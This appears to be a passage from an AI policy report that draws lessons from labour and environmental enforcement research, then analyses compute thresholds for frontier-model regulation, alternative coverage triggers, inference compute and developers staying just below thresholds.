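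So employers evaded part of the new requirement, but this cancelled only about 15% of the gain. Fisman and Wei also found more evasion at higher tax rates, but in their study the revenue lost to evasion outweighed the gain from a higher rate at the average tax rate. Together, the two studies suggest that a regulator should expect some extra evasion from a stricter rule, and that this evasion is a poor argument against the rule unless it cancels most of the gain.

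The evidence on wages is weaker than the precise range suggests. When the U.S. Department of Labor reviewed *Understanding “wage theft”* (2026), it rated the causal evidence as low because Clemens and Strain had not shown that the workers they compared were similar before the increases. People also misremember their pay, and these errors can look like underpayment in a survey.

The department's reviewers note that underpayment rose after new legislation increased the minimum wage, while the study detected no significant link for increases that states had tied to inflation in advance. Clemens and Strain also found that compliance appears to improve when firms and workers have had more time to adjust. A rule tightened on a timetable announced years ahead may therefore be evaded less than one tightened suddenly by the same amount. But increases tied to inflation are usually small, and their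 size, rather than the advance notice, could explain the result.

### Strict exposure limits and the pace of rulemaking

A strict standard can also reduce protection by slowing the agency that writes the rules. John Mendeloff made this argument about OSHA, which limits workers' exposure to toxic substances, in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981) and developed it in a 1988 book. By 1981 OSHA had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding, but it had not acted on more than thirty other limits that the government's research institute had recommended.

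Mendeloff blamed part of the delay on strictness. OSHA usually sought the strictest limit that would survive in court, which required a great deal of evidence and gave industry a strong reason to sue. The only major rule that industry did not challenge was a 1977 limit on the chemical acrylonitrile, which OSHA had made less strict than was technically feasible.

Mendeloff imagined an agency that could issue either one standard a year that cuts exposure to a substance by 95%, or five that each cut exposure to a different substance by 50%. If all the substances are equally harmful and harm is proportional to exposure, the strict standard removes 0.95 of one substance's harm and the five milder ones together remove 2.5. This result depends on the assumed ratio of five to one. With two mild standards for each strict one, the advantage almost disappears. Mendeloff conceded that the empirical case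 was "much weaker" than the conceptual one.

The cost estimates behind the charge of overregulation were also unreliable. Mendeloff cited $20.2 million for each cancer death that the arsenic standard would prevent, whereas Viscusi later gave almost $70 million per expected life saved. Mendeloff's figure for asbestos was below $200,000, so at least one of the same agency's strict standards appeared to save lives at a low cost.

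Two legal scholars, Thomas McGarity and Sidney Shapiro, raised the main objection to Mendeloff. According to Shapiro's survey of the research on FindLaw, they had evidence that employers profit from delaying even modest rules. If so, employers would resist a milder standard nearly as much, and the better remedy would be to make it easier for OSHA to win in court. A later federal audit, GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), found that OSHA standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. Experts and officials blamed the delays on procedural requirements, shifting priorities and a rigorous standard of judicial review.

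OSHA tried something close to Mendeloff's remedy in 1989, when it issued limits for 428 substances in one proceeding, tightening 212 existing limits and adding 164 new ones. Industry groups sued, and so did the main union federation, which thought the limits protected workers too little. In *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992), a federal appeals court struck down the whole set. The judges accepted that OSHA could handle many substances at once, but they required substantial evidence for each limit, so grouping the limits did not reduce what OSHA had to prove.

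An AI agency would face the same difficulty if it had to justify a separate limit for every dangerous capability. The American state laws avoid this problem by letting each developer write its own standard.

### Safety inspections chosen by lottery

Instead of making a standard stricter, regulators can enforce the existing one harder. Simply comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones would not show whether this works, because inspectors tend to visit the dangerous ones. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's regulator had assigned at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no sign of harm to employment, sales or business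 survival.

The true fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections* is also less of an experiment than its title implies, because the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the pool for random selection and had to build a comparison group themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore classes the study as non-experimental in its review and gives it a moderate rating.

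The same team then studied a federal programme that assigned inspections by lottery among 13,251 of the country's more hazardous workplaces. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by only 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, over about four years. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is a conservative estimate because OSHA later inspected 24% of the comparison workplaces too. The team's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9%, over five years. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 on average, which implies a cost of roughly $1,400 to $4,300 per serious injury avoided, excluding employers' spending on repairs.

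Even on the lower estimate, an inspection looks like good value. But these studies measure what happens at a workplace after a visit, not how much the fear of a visit changes behaviour elsewhere, which is the effect that matters most in Becker's model.

Older research gives a reason not to equate compliance with safety. Bartel and Thomas (1985), one of the studies Shapiro reviews on FindLaw, found that OSHA enforcement increased compliance by 26% compared with no enforcement, but that compliance was only weakly linked to injuries. Most accidents have several causes, such as fatigue or poor training, and many OSHA rules dealt only with equipment. The simple model omits this problem because it assumes that a firm becomes safer when it follows the rule.

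### Extra inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which covered 960 industrial plants according to J-PAL's page on the study. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants, raising it to the minimum the regulator's own rules prescribed. They also assigned the extra visits at random, so inspectors could not choose where to go.

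Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study that the experiment made the regulator more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, and compliance rose only slightly.

The extra visits seem to have done little because they were assigned at random, so most went to plants that were not the main problem. When inspectors could choose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and those they expected to be the dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the data, not directly from the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra visits did little.

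In the formula c ≤ πP, doubling the inspection rate should double the expected penalty. It did not in Gujarat, because the regulator reserved its costly penalties largely for extreme polluters, so extra inspections added little to an ordinary plant's expected penalty. A legislature that orders one inspection per firm per year may nominally raise π without changing the expected penalty for the worst offenders.

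Discretion worked well in Gujarat even though the regulator had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. The American evidence also favours targeting inspections. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit, and nearly as many by sending them where it predicted the most injuries. But if an agency uses reported injuries to decide whom to inspect, employers in dangerous industries have a reason to report fewer, a point Shapiro's survey takes from a 1988 paper by Ruser and Smith.

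### Water pollution and the cost of inspections

Inspections had more encouraging results under American water pollution law. A 1990 study by Wesley Magat and Viscusi found that pulp and paper mills discharged about 20% less oxygen-depleting waste after an inspection. These mills were large and had to report their discharges regularly, so the regulator knew far more about them than its counterpart in Gujarat knew about most factories. But the mills measured the discharges themselves, and the regulator did not choose at random which mills to inspect. Some of the 20% drop could reflect more careful reporting, or a return to normal after a bad quarter that had prompted the inspection.

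Inspections also cost money, which cost-benefit studies of a standard often leave out. Heyes cites Mark Cohen's estimate that preventing one more gallon of oil from spilling into American coastal waters cost $5.50 in the mid-1980s. The shipping industry bore $3.98 of that, and the other $1.52, more than a quarter, went on additional Coast Guard patrols. A target that looks worthwhile when only the industry's costs are counted may not be once enforcement costs are added.

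### The Harrington paradox and escalating enforcement

In Connecticut, firms appeared to comply most of the time even though fines were rare and small. The simple theory cannot explain this pattern, which economists call the Harrington paradox after Winston Harrington's 1988 work.

An invented example shows how much compliance a regulator can get by being harder on firms with a recent breach, as in Harrington's explanation. Suppose compliance costs a firm 10 a year and the maximum fine is 8. The firm will not comply even if an inspector comes every year. Now suppose the regulator divides firms into an ordinary list and a watch list. A firm that breaks the rule while on the ordinary list has a 20% chance each year of being caught, and if caught it is only moved to the watch list. An inspector visits firms on the watch list every year and fines any breach, but a firm returns to the ordinary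 list after one year of compliance.

A firm that never complies ends up on the watch list permanently and pays 8 a year. If it complies only while it is on the list, it pays nothing for an average of five years and then 10 for one year, or about 1.7 a year. The firm therefore complies one year in six, although the fine alone would never have persuaded it to. The regulator never collects a fine, so an outsider who looked only at fines would think there was no enforcement.

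The firm complies in only one year out of six, but the regulator can raise that by requiring a longer clean record before it takes a firm off the watch list. If it requires 15 years, the firm complies for 15 years out of every 20, at an average cost of 7.5 a year, slightly less than the fine. However, inspectors then have to visit in most years, and the firm will comply only if it cares about savings 15 years away.

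Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer's *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020) estimated the value of treating repeat offenders more harshly. Under American air pollution law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations as a high-priority violator, which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. The paper used enforcement records to fit a model of how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment. It estimated that if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but kept overall fines the same, the damage from pollution would increase by 164%. Nobody has tested this change, so the estimate depends on how the model represents plants' expectations. Even if the true effect were a third as large, it would still matter more than most plausible changes in the average fine.

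Part of the paradox may be an illusion, though. Heyes points out that an agency that inspects less finds fewer violations, which can raise the official compliance rate. American auditors once estimated that 65% of regulated sources might be exceeding their air pollution limits, and in Britain the Environment Agency put average compliance with numerical limits on trade discharges at 74%. Firms do seem to comply more than the fines alone would justify, but the official figures exaggerate how much more.

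### What carries over to AI

OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). The AI laws place their heaviest duties on a small number of large developers, and a regulator with a few dozen competent staff could examine them all each year. The very low chance of inspection that weakens much labour and environmental enforcement therefore need not be a problem for AI rules.

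The difficulty in Gujarat could recur inside each AI company. A large developer runs many experiments and keeps several versions of each model, and an inspector has time to look closely at only a few. An inspector who must follow the same checklist at every firm is in much the same position as the Gujarat inspectors on their random visits. Letting inspectors follow their suspicions would probably be better, but those suspicions need to be well informed, and the developer's own staff will usually know far more about the model than the inspector does.

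Escalating enforcement suits a small industry because the regulator can easily keep track of each firm's record. It works for late reports, incomplete documents and carelessly run tests, but not for a breach that could itself cause a catastrophe, because it treats first offences leniently. It also depends on firms caring about later penalties. A developer that believes the next two years will decide who leads the industry may not care much about spending the following five on a watch list.

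Averages from other fields are less useful for AI because there are so few firms. A finding that underpayment cancels 15% of a wage increase combines the behaviour of a great many employers, so one more dishonest employer hardly changes it. Suppose instead that a testing rule covers five developers, and one of them accounts for half of the expected harm. If that developer evades the rule and the other four comply, the rule loses half of its protection even though 80% of firms are compliant. Regulators should therefore ask how each large developer would respond, and treat the rates from other fields as a rough guide to what is possible.

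Mendeloff's argument probably applies more strongly to AI. Mendeloff worried that even if industry agreed with unions or environmentalists to sue only over standards beyond certain bounds, almost any single firm could afford a lawsuit that would undo the agreement. The largest AI developers can certainly afford to sue, and each has far more at stake in an AI rule than a typical employer has in a limit on one chemical.

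The biggest difference between these fields and AI is in the data on harm. Levine and colleagues counted injuries at 818 workplaces, and their estimate still had a wide margin of error. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and a new rule halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 95% with the rule and 90% without it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore give a regulator almost no evidence of whether the rule had worked, and a catastrophe in the third year would not prove that it had failed.

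Regulators will have to rely on more frequent events, such as minor incidents, failed safeguards and breaches of a developer's own framework. But the studies of OSHA show that compliance can improve while harm hardly changes, and that firms may report fewer incidents if each report makes an inspection more likely. A regulator can limit underreporting by checking samples of developers' internal records against their reports, including at developers that have reported nothing.

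## Choosing a compute threshold

Inspections and fines only matter for firms that a rule covers. Under most AI rules, coverage depends on the amount of compute used to train a model, with thresholds of 10^26 operations in the three American states and 10^25 in the EU. To choose or judge a threshold, it helps to know where a model's compute figure comes from and how well it tracks danger.

### Estimating a model's training compute

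For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

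Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is well above the EU's threshold but only about a third of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is roughly this size, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that several developers have adopted this "mixture of experts" design because it needs much less computation. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

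Another way to estimate training compute is to start from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 16,000 chips would need about 12 weeks to train the example model. In practice they would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so an estimate also has to include the share of the maximum speed they achieve.

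A developer knows all these quantities, but outsiders often have to estimate them. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on how speculative they are. If an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 is accurate to within a factor of 3, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26. The model would be above the EU's threshold but could be on either side of California's. To decide cases near a threshold, a regulator therefore needs the developer's figures or records from the data centre.

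The law also has to specify which computation counts toward the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute, and at most about 14%, in the cases they knew of. A recital of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and the New York and Illinois laws also count later training. The broader definition looks better now that developers get more of their improvements from later stages, though it requires more record-keeping.

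Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. According to Steptoe, the EU's AI Office expects them to do so before a large run and to notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold, even if training is not complete.

### The argument over compute as a measure of risk

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the EU had adopted its own threshold and California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

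Heim and Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in 2024. Their argument rests on "scaling laws", the regular pattern by which a model's prediction errors shrink as developers use more compute to train it. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. They also attract more users, so their failures can affect more people.

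Compute also has practical advantages. It is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training, and the company that runs the data centre can check the figure without learning how the model works. It is also roughly proportional to the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small companies. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give much the same reasons in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and add that a high threshold also spares university researchers.

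The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that compute predicts risk poorly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much depends on how people use a model after training.

Better training methods are one reason a compute threshold is unstable. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For a model of a given size, the formula therefore gives less than a sixth of the compute. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and less than the EU's threshold within three.

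Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what a threshold is for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and think it should only identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations should then determine which safeguards each model needs. If a law does require precautions based on compute alone, they say, developers should be able to drop them once they prove unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues take the same position and call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

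This reply works well for large models that turn out to be harmless, because their developers lose only the cost of a check. It works much less well for small models that turn out to be dangerous, because models below the threshold are never checked. It also depends on the duties at the threshold being light, but the EU's duties above 10^25 go well beyond a check. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission disagrees, all the duties apply.

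Newsom's veto message in September 2024 raised an objection similar to Hooker's, that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. Newsom then asked three scholars to lead a study of the options. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised against using training compute alone and suggested that, if used at all, it may work best as a low-cost first filter. California's SB 53, which passed three months after the report, kept the 10^26 threshold and combined it with a revenue test for the heavier duties.

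Neither the critics nor the defenders can show that 10^25 or 10^26 is the right number. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out that the EU and American regulators chose different figures without explaining why. The Commission has said only that the capabilities of models above its threshold are not yet well enough understood. The AI company Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point", which is probably about as strong a defence of the exact figure as anyone can give.

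### How many models each line catches

Epoch AI's list of individual models, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 operations. They came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached that level. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26.

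Two forecasts from spring 2025 suggest how fast these numbers grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected total AI computation, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their counts are cumulative, so they include older models.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 (90% range) | Models above 10^26 (90% range) |
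|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar figure for the higher threshold. It forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

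Kumar and Manning's forecast for the EU's threshold has held up so far. The midpoint of their figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models, and Epoch AI counted 33 in mid-2025. This is a weak test, because about 30 of those models already existed when the forecast came out. The forecast also implies that 32 more models will pass the threshold during 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months.

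The forecast for 10^26 is harder to check. Epoch AI has since estimated xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, which brings the known total to three, the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025. The true number is probably higher, because Epoch AI could not estimate compute for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run well into 2026, although compute for frontier language models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020. Secrecy seems a more likely explanation than a complete halt in growth. As public estimates get worse, a regulator that relies on them will more often miss developers crossing the threshold.

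There are also reasons to expect slower growth. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase in scale since 2018, and Epoch AI suggests that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The results of extra scale have also sometimes been disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's developers pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

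A particular law could cover fewer or more models than these figures suggest. Some developers offer their models only in China, which would put those models outside the EU's reach. But Epoch AI counts a model and its later variants once, so a law that treats each substantially modified version as a new model could cover many more.

The workload also depends on whether a duty applies to models or to companies. If the EU had to examine every new model above 10^25 in depth, it would do 32 examinations in 2026 and 48 in 2028, based on the median forecast. If it examined each developer once a year instead, it would do at most 12 a year, based on the mid-2025 list.

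A legislature could keep the number of covered models steady by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 35. With Grok 4 as the benchmark, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, and the example model with 400 billion parameters would no longer be covered.

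The drawback of a relative threshold is that it can exempt a model merely because a rival has trained a bigger one. If 3.6 × 10^25 operations are enough to produce a model that helps with biological weapons, that model is no safer once larger models exist. A relative threshold also gives developers less notice. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator might fix the threshold for three months at a time, but a large model can take longer than that to plan and train. A relative threshold makes more sense when the main concern is new and poorly understood capabilities.

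### Revenue, research spending, capability and designation

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers into properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself and its impact. They recommend choosing one that fits the rule's purpose, then asking when the developer will know that it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. Outside verification matters because a firm that alone decides whether a law applies to it may decide that it does not, and they cite an earlier AI law in New York as an example.

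| Trigger | When a developer knows it is covered | Can outsiders check? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, approximately | Yes, with data-centre records | Crude guide to risk |
| Company revenue | After the accounting year | Yes, from accounts | Misses small firms with powerful models |
| Spending on AI research | During or after the accounting year | With access to detailed accounts | Includes harmless research |
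| Tested capability | After at least some training | Yes, by repeating the tests | Needs tests that people trust |
| Number of users | After release | Difficult if anyone can download the model | Comes too late for checks before release |
| Designation by a regulator | When the regulator decides | The regulator makes the finding itself | Slow and less predictable |

Revenue is easy to verify, but it is a poor guide to how influential or risky a company's models are. Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of company size because small firms can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown. Such measures can also cover a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

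California's combination solves the second problem, since a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no heavy duties unless it also trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It doesn't solve the first, because a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $50 million a year has only the lighter duties, however dangerous the model is. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

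Lawmakers can also join two triggers with "or". A law that applied its full duties above 10^26 operations or above $500 million in revenue from AI models would cover both the start-up and a large AI company that had reached a high level of capability with only 5 × 10^25 operations. It would also cover more companies unnecessarily, so this version suits duties that are cheap to meet.

A threshold based on research spending would count work that a training compute threshold leaves out. Developers run many experiments before a final training run, and Epoch AI finds that final runs make up only a small fraction of their spending on compute for research and development. The share was about 12% for the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its video models, and similar for OpenAI. A spending threshold would still cover a company that uses experiments to make its models more efficient.

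A threshold set as a fixed sum of money goes out of date about as quickly as one set as a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so a law based on research spending would need accounting rules to separate research from customer service costs.

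A threshold based on research spending suits regulating the company instead of the model, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. Both also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a broader proposal for outside audits. It explains that assessing one model at a time can miss a lot, because risk also depends on a company's computer security, its management and its use of models that it never releases. For example, an auditor who finds a released model safe has learned little about a stronger one that the company's own researchers already use.

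The American state laws combine model-level and company-level rules. Training a single model with more than 10^26 operations brings a developer under the law, but the framework it must then publish also covers the company's security and its internal use of models. This seems sensible, because compute is easier to define than "a leading AI company", and most of the relevant safety practices apply to the whole company.

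Brundage and colleagues define a "frontier" model by its performance, as one no more than a year behind the best models. That would cover more than the famous companies. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. That model would count as frontier whatever its training compute or its developer's revenue.

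Tested capability is the measure closest to what lawmakers worry about. If the danger is AI-assisted hacking, a test of hacking ability is more relevant than a count of operations, and the American voluntary framework already selects models this way. However, testing requires a model to test, so it cannot trigger a duty to secure the weights from the first day of training. Someone also has to decide which models to test. Heim and Koessler therefore propose applying a compute threshold first and testing capability second, with the test results determining the safeguards.

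Lawmakers can also set a separate compute threshold for a field that especially worries them. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies uses 10^24 for such models, a tenth of the level at which it prohibits investments involving other AI systems.

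The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) confirm that it can designate a model as posing systemic risk without relying on the 10^25 FLOP presumption. It can consider the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users, including whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use the model. A scientific panel can alert it to models that fall below the numerical thresholds. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. It can also amend the compute threshold without new legislation, though Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that it had not committed to doing so despite calls from experts and governments.

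Designation is the best way to cover a dangerous small model, provided the regulator knows the model exists. It is a poor main rule because a developer cannot prepare for duties that depend on a later decision, and a company with good lawyers may contest that decision while the model stays on the market. It works better as an exception to a compute threshold, with published criteria and a short deadline.

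### Computation after training

A compute threshold counts only the computation used to train a model, but the model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses to answer, which is called inference. A model can work through a problem in many steps, or attempt it a hundred times and keep the best answer. It can also run as an agent, with software that lets it use tools, store notes and work on a task for hours.

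A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. The example model therefore uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it makes 100 attempts at a problem and writes a million tokens in each, it uses about 8 × 10^19, or 100,000 times as many. The extra compute could let it solve a hard problem that it would otherwise fail. Yet all 100 attempts together use less than 1/400,000 of the model's training compute, and none of this use counts towards the threshold.

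Ansari gives a more dramatic example: a capability that would need 10^26 training operations if the model answered in one pass might need only 10^24 with heavy computation when the model is used. The saving will vary between tasks, but a hundredfold saving would take a model from California's threshold to well below the EU's. Ansari points out that neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's earlier one included computation during use.

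Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year before its November 2026 analysis, while overall computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. A model that passed its safety tests with little compute per task may later run with much more, without any change to its weights.

Distillation creates another gap because training a small model on the outputs of a large one can transfer much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's RAISE Act, as it became law in December 2025, addressed this by also covering models distilled from a covered model. A March 2026 amendment then brought the law's coverage into line with California's.

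Adding a threshold for the computation used to run models would not work well. Total use mostly reflects popularity, so a harmless homework assistant with 100 million users would exceed the threshold long before a hacking agent with 50 users. The developer also may not control this computation, since customers can run open-weight models on their own machines. Cloud companies could watch for suspicious patterns of use, but Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs.

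A more workable approach is to keep training compute as the first filter and test each covered model with the tools and computing power that a determined user could afford. The developer would have to repeat the test when these change a great deal. The regulator would still depend on designation to cover models below the threshold.

### A low line with light duties or a high line with heavy ones

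The right compute threshold depends on what developers must do once they cross it. If they only have to notify the authorities, the cost is small, so it matters less if the threshold covers many harmless models. But if they must spend months on testing and outside review, a threshold that covers mostly harmless models can waste a lot of money.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 100 models are trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and 20 of those with more than 10^26. Each of the 20 carries 5 units of expected harm, and the other 80 carry 0.5 each on average, so the total is 140 units. Light duties (a notice, a short capability test and incident reports) cost $1 million per model and remove 15% of its harm. Heavy duties, which include the light ones, cost $10 million per model and remove half. Suppose also that every developer complies and none shrinks its model to stay below a threshold.

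| Rule | Harm removed (out of 140) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light duties above 10^25 | 21 | $100 million |
| Heavy duties above 10^26 | 50 | $200 million |
| Light duties above 10^25, heavy duties above 10^26 | 56 | $280 million |
| Heavy duties above 10^25 | 70 | $1,000 million |

If a legislature can set only one threshold, a high one with heavy duties removes more harm in this example because the largest models account for most of it. A low threshold with light duties would do better only if the 80 smaller models together accounted for more than 233 units of harm, over twice as much as the 20 largest. That could happen if training methods improve enough that dangerous abilities become common in models below 10^26.

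The low line is more valuable when the regulator can act on what it learns. Suppose 8 of the 80 smaller models carry 4 units each, and the other 72 share the remaining 8 units. The short test identifies 6 of the 8 dangerous models, and the regulator imposes heavy duties on those 6. The combined rule then removes about 64 units instead of 56, for an extra $54 million. Imposing heavy duties on all 80 would remove about 6 more units but cost another $666 million.

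Existing laws already use more than one threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains that under the EU's guidelines, a sufficiently versatile model counts as general-purpose from 10^23 operations. Its provider then has light duties, and the heavy ones begin at 10^25. The US Treasury's investment rule uses the same two thresholds. Investors must notify the government of certain deals involving AI systems above 10^23 operations and may not make such deals above 10^25.

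A compute threshold that suits heavy duties today may be too low in a few years. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 17 months. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 24 models will have passed the American threshold by the end of 2026, about as many as had passed the EU's two years earlier. This is a reason to raise the threshold for heavy duties as the number of covered models grows, unless tests show that models near the old threshold are still dangerous. The threshold for light duties can stay where it is, or even move down as training becomes more efficient.

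By this standard, the American states' rules are odd because they combine fairly light duties with a high threshold. The states could keep the present duties at 10^26 and ask developers of models above 10^25 only to register them and report the results of a short capability test. The results would show which smaller models are dangerous, but the states would also need the power to designate those models before they could do much about them.

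## Firms that stay just below a threshold

Crossing a compute threshold triggers several duties at once. A developer whose largest model took 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under the American state laws on frontier AI. If the model had taken 1.01 × 10^26 operations, the developer would have to report on the model and on serious incidents, and also publish a safety framework if it earned enough. The two models would probably be about equally capable. Pistillo and colleagues note that performance occasionally jumps as compute grows, but there is no reason to expect a jump exactly at the legal threshold.

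A developer that planned a model slightly above the threshold may prefer to make it slightly smaller. If many developers do this, models cluster just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

### How far a developer will cut a training run

Suppose, using invented figures, that reducing a training run to the threshold costs a developer $400 million times the square of the cut, with the cut expressed as a fraction of the threshold. A small cut then costs very little, but the cost rises steeply as the cut grows. Suppose also that complying with the duties that apply above the threshold costs $16 million.

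Suppose the duties cost $16 million, and a developer that stops at the threshold loses $400 million times the square of the extra compute it wanted, measured as a share of the threshold. A developer that wanted 10% more compute than the threshold loses $4 million (400 × 0.1²) by stopping there, so it stops and avoids the duties. One that wanted 30% more would lose $36 million, so it accepts the duties. The loss equals the cost of the duties at 20%, so every developer that wanted up to 20% more than the threshold stops at it. If the duties cost four times as much, or $64 million, this range doubles to 40%.

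Suppose that 100 planned runs lie between one and ten times the threshold, with the same number in each doubling of compute. Firms would scale down about 8 of them to just below the threshold if the duties cost $16 million, and about 15 if they cost $64 million. The costlier duties would therefore cover 85 models instead of 92. If all the models are equally dangerous, they would still prevent more harm overall as long as they prevented at least 8% more per covered model. Bunching on this scale is a reason to design the threshold carefully, but a weak argument against strict duties.

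The range could be wider for AI than these figures, because better training methods let a developer get more out of a smaller run. If they halve the cost of a cut, the range for the $16 million package grows from 20% to 28%. But frontier compute is growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate a developer passes through the 20% range in about six weeks and the 40% range in two and a half months. For the leading companies, bunching might therefore do little more than delay when they cross the threshold. A company that grows slowly, or whose customers are happy with a model of a certain size, could stay below the threshold for years.

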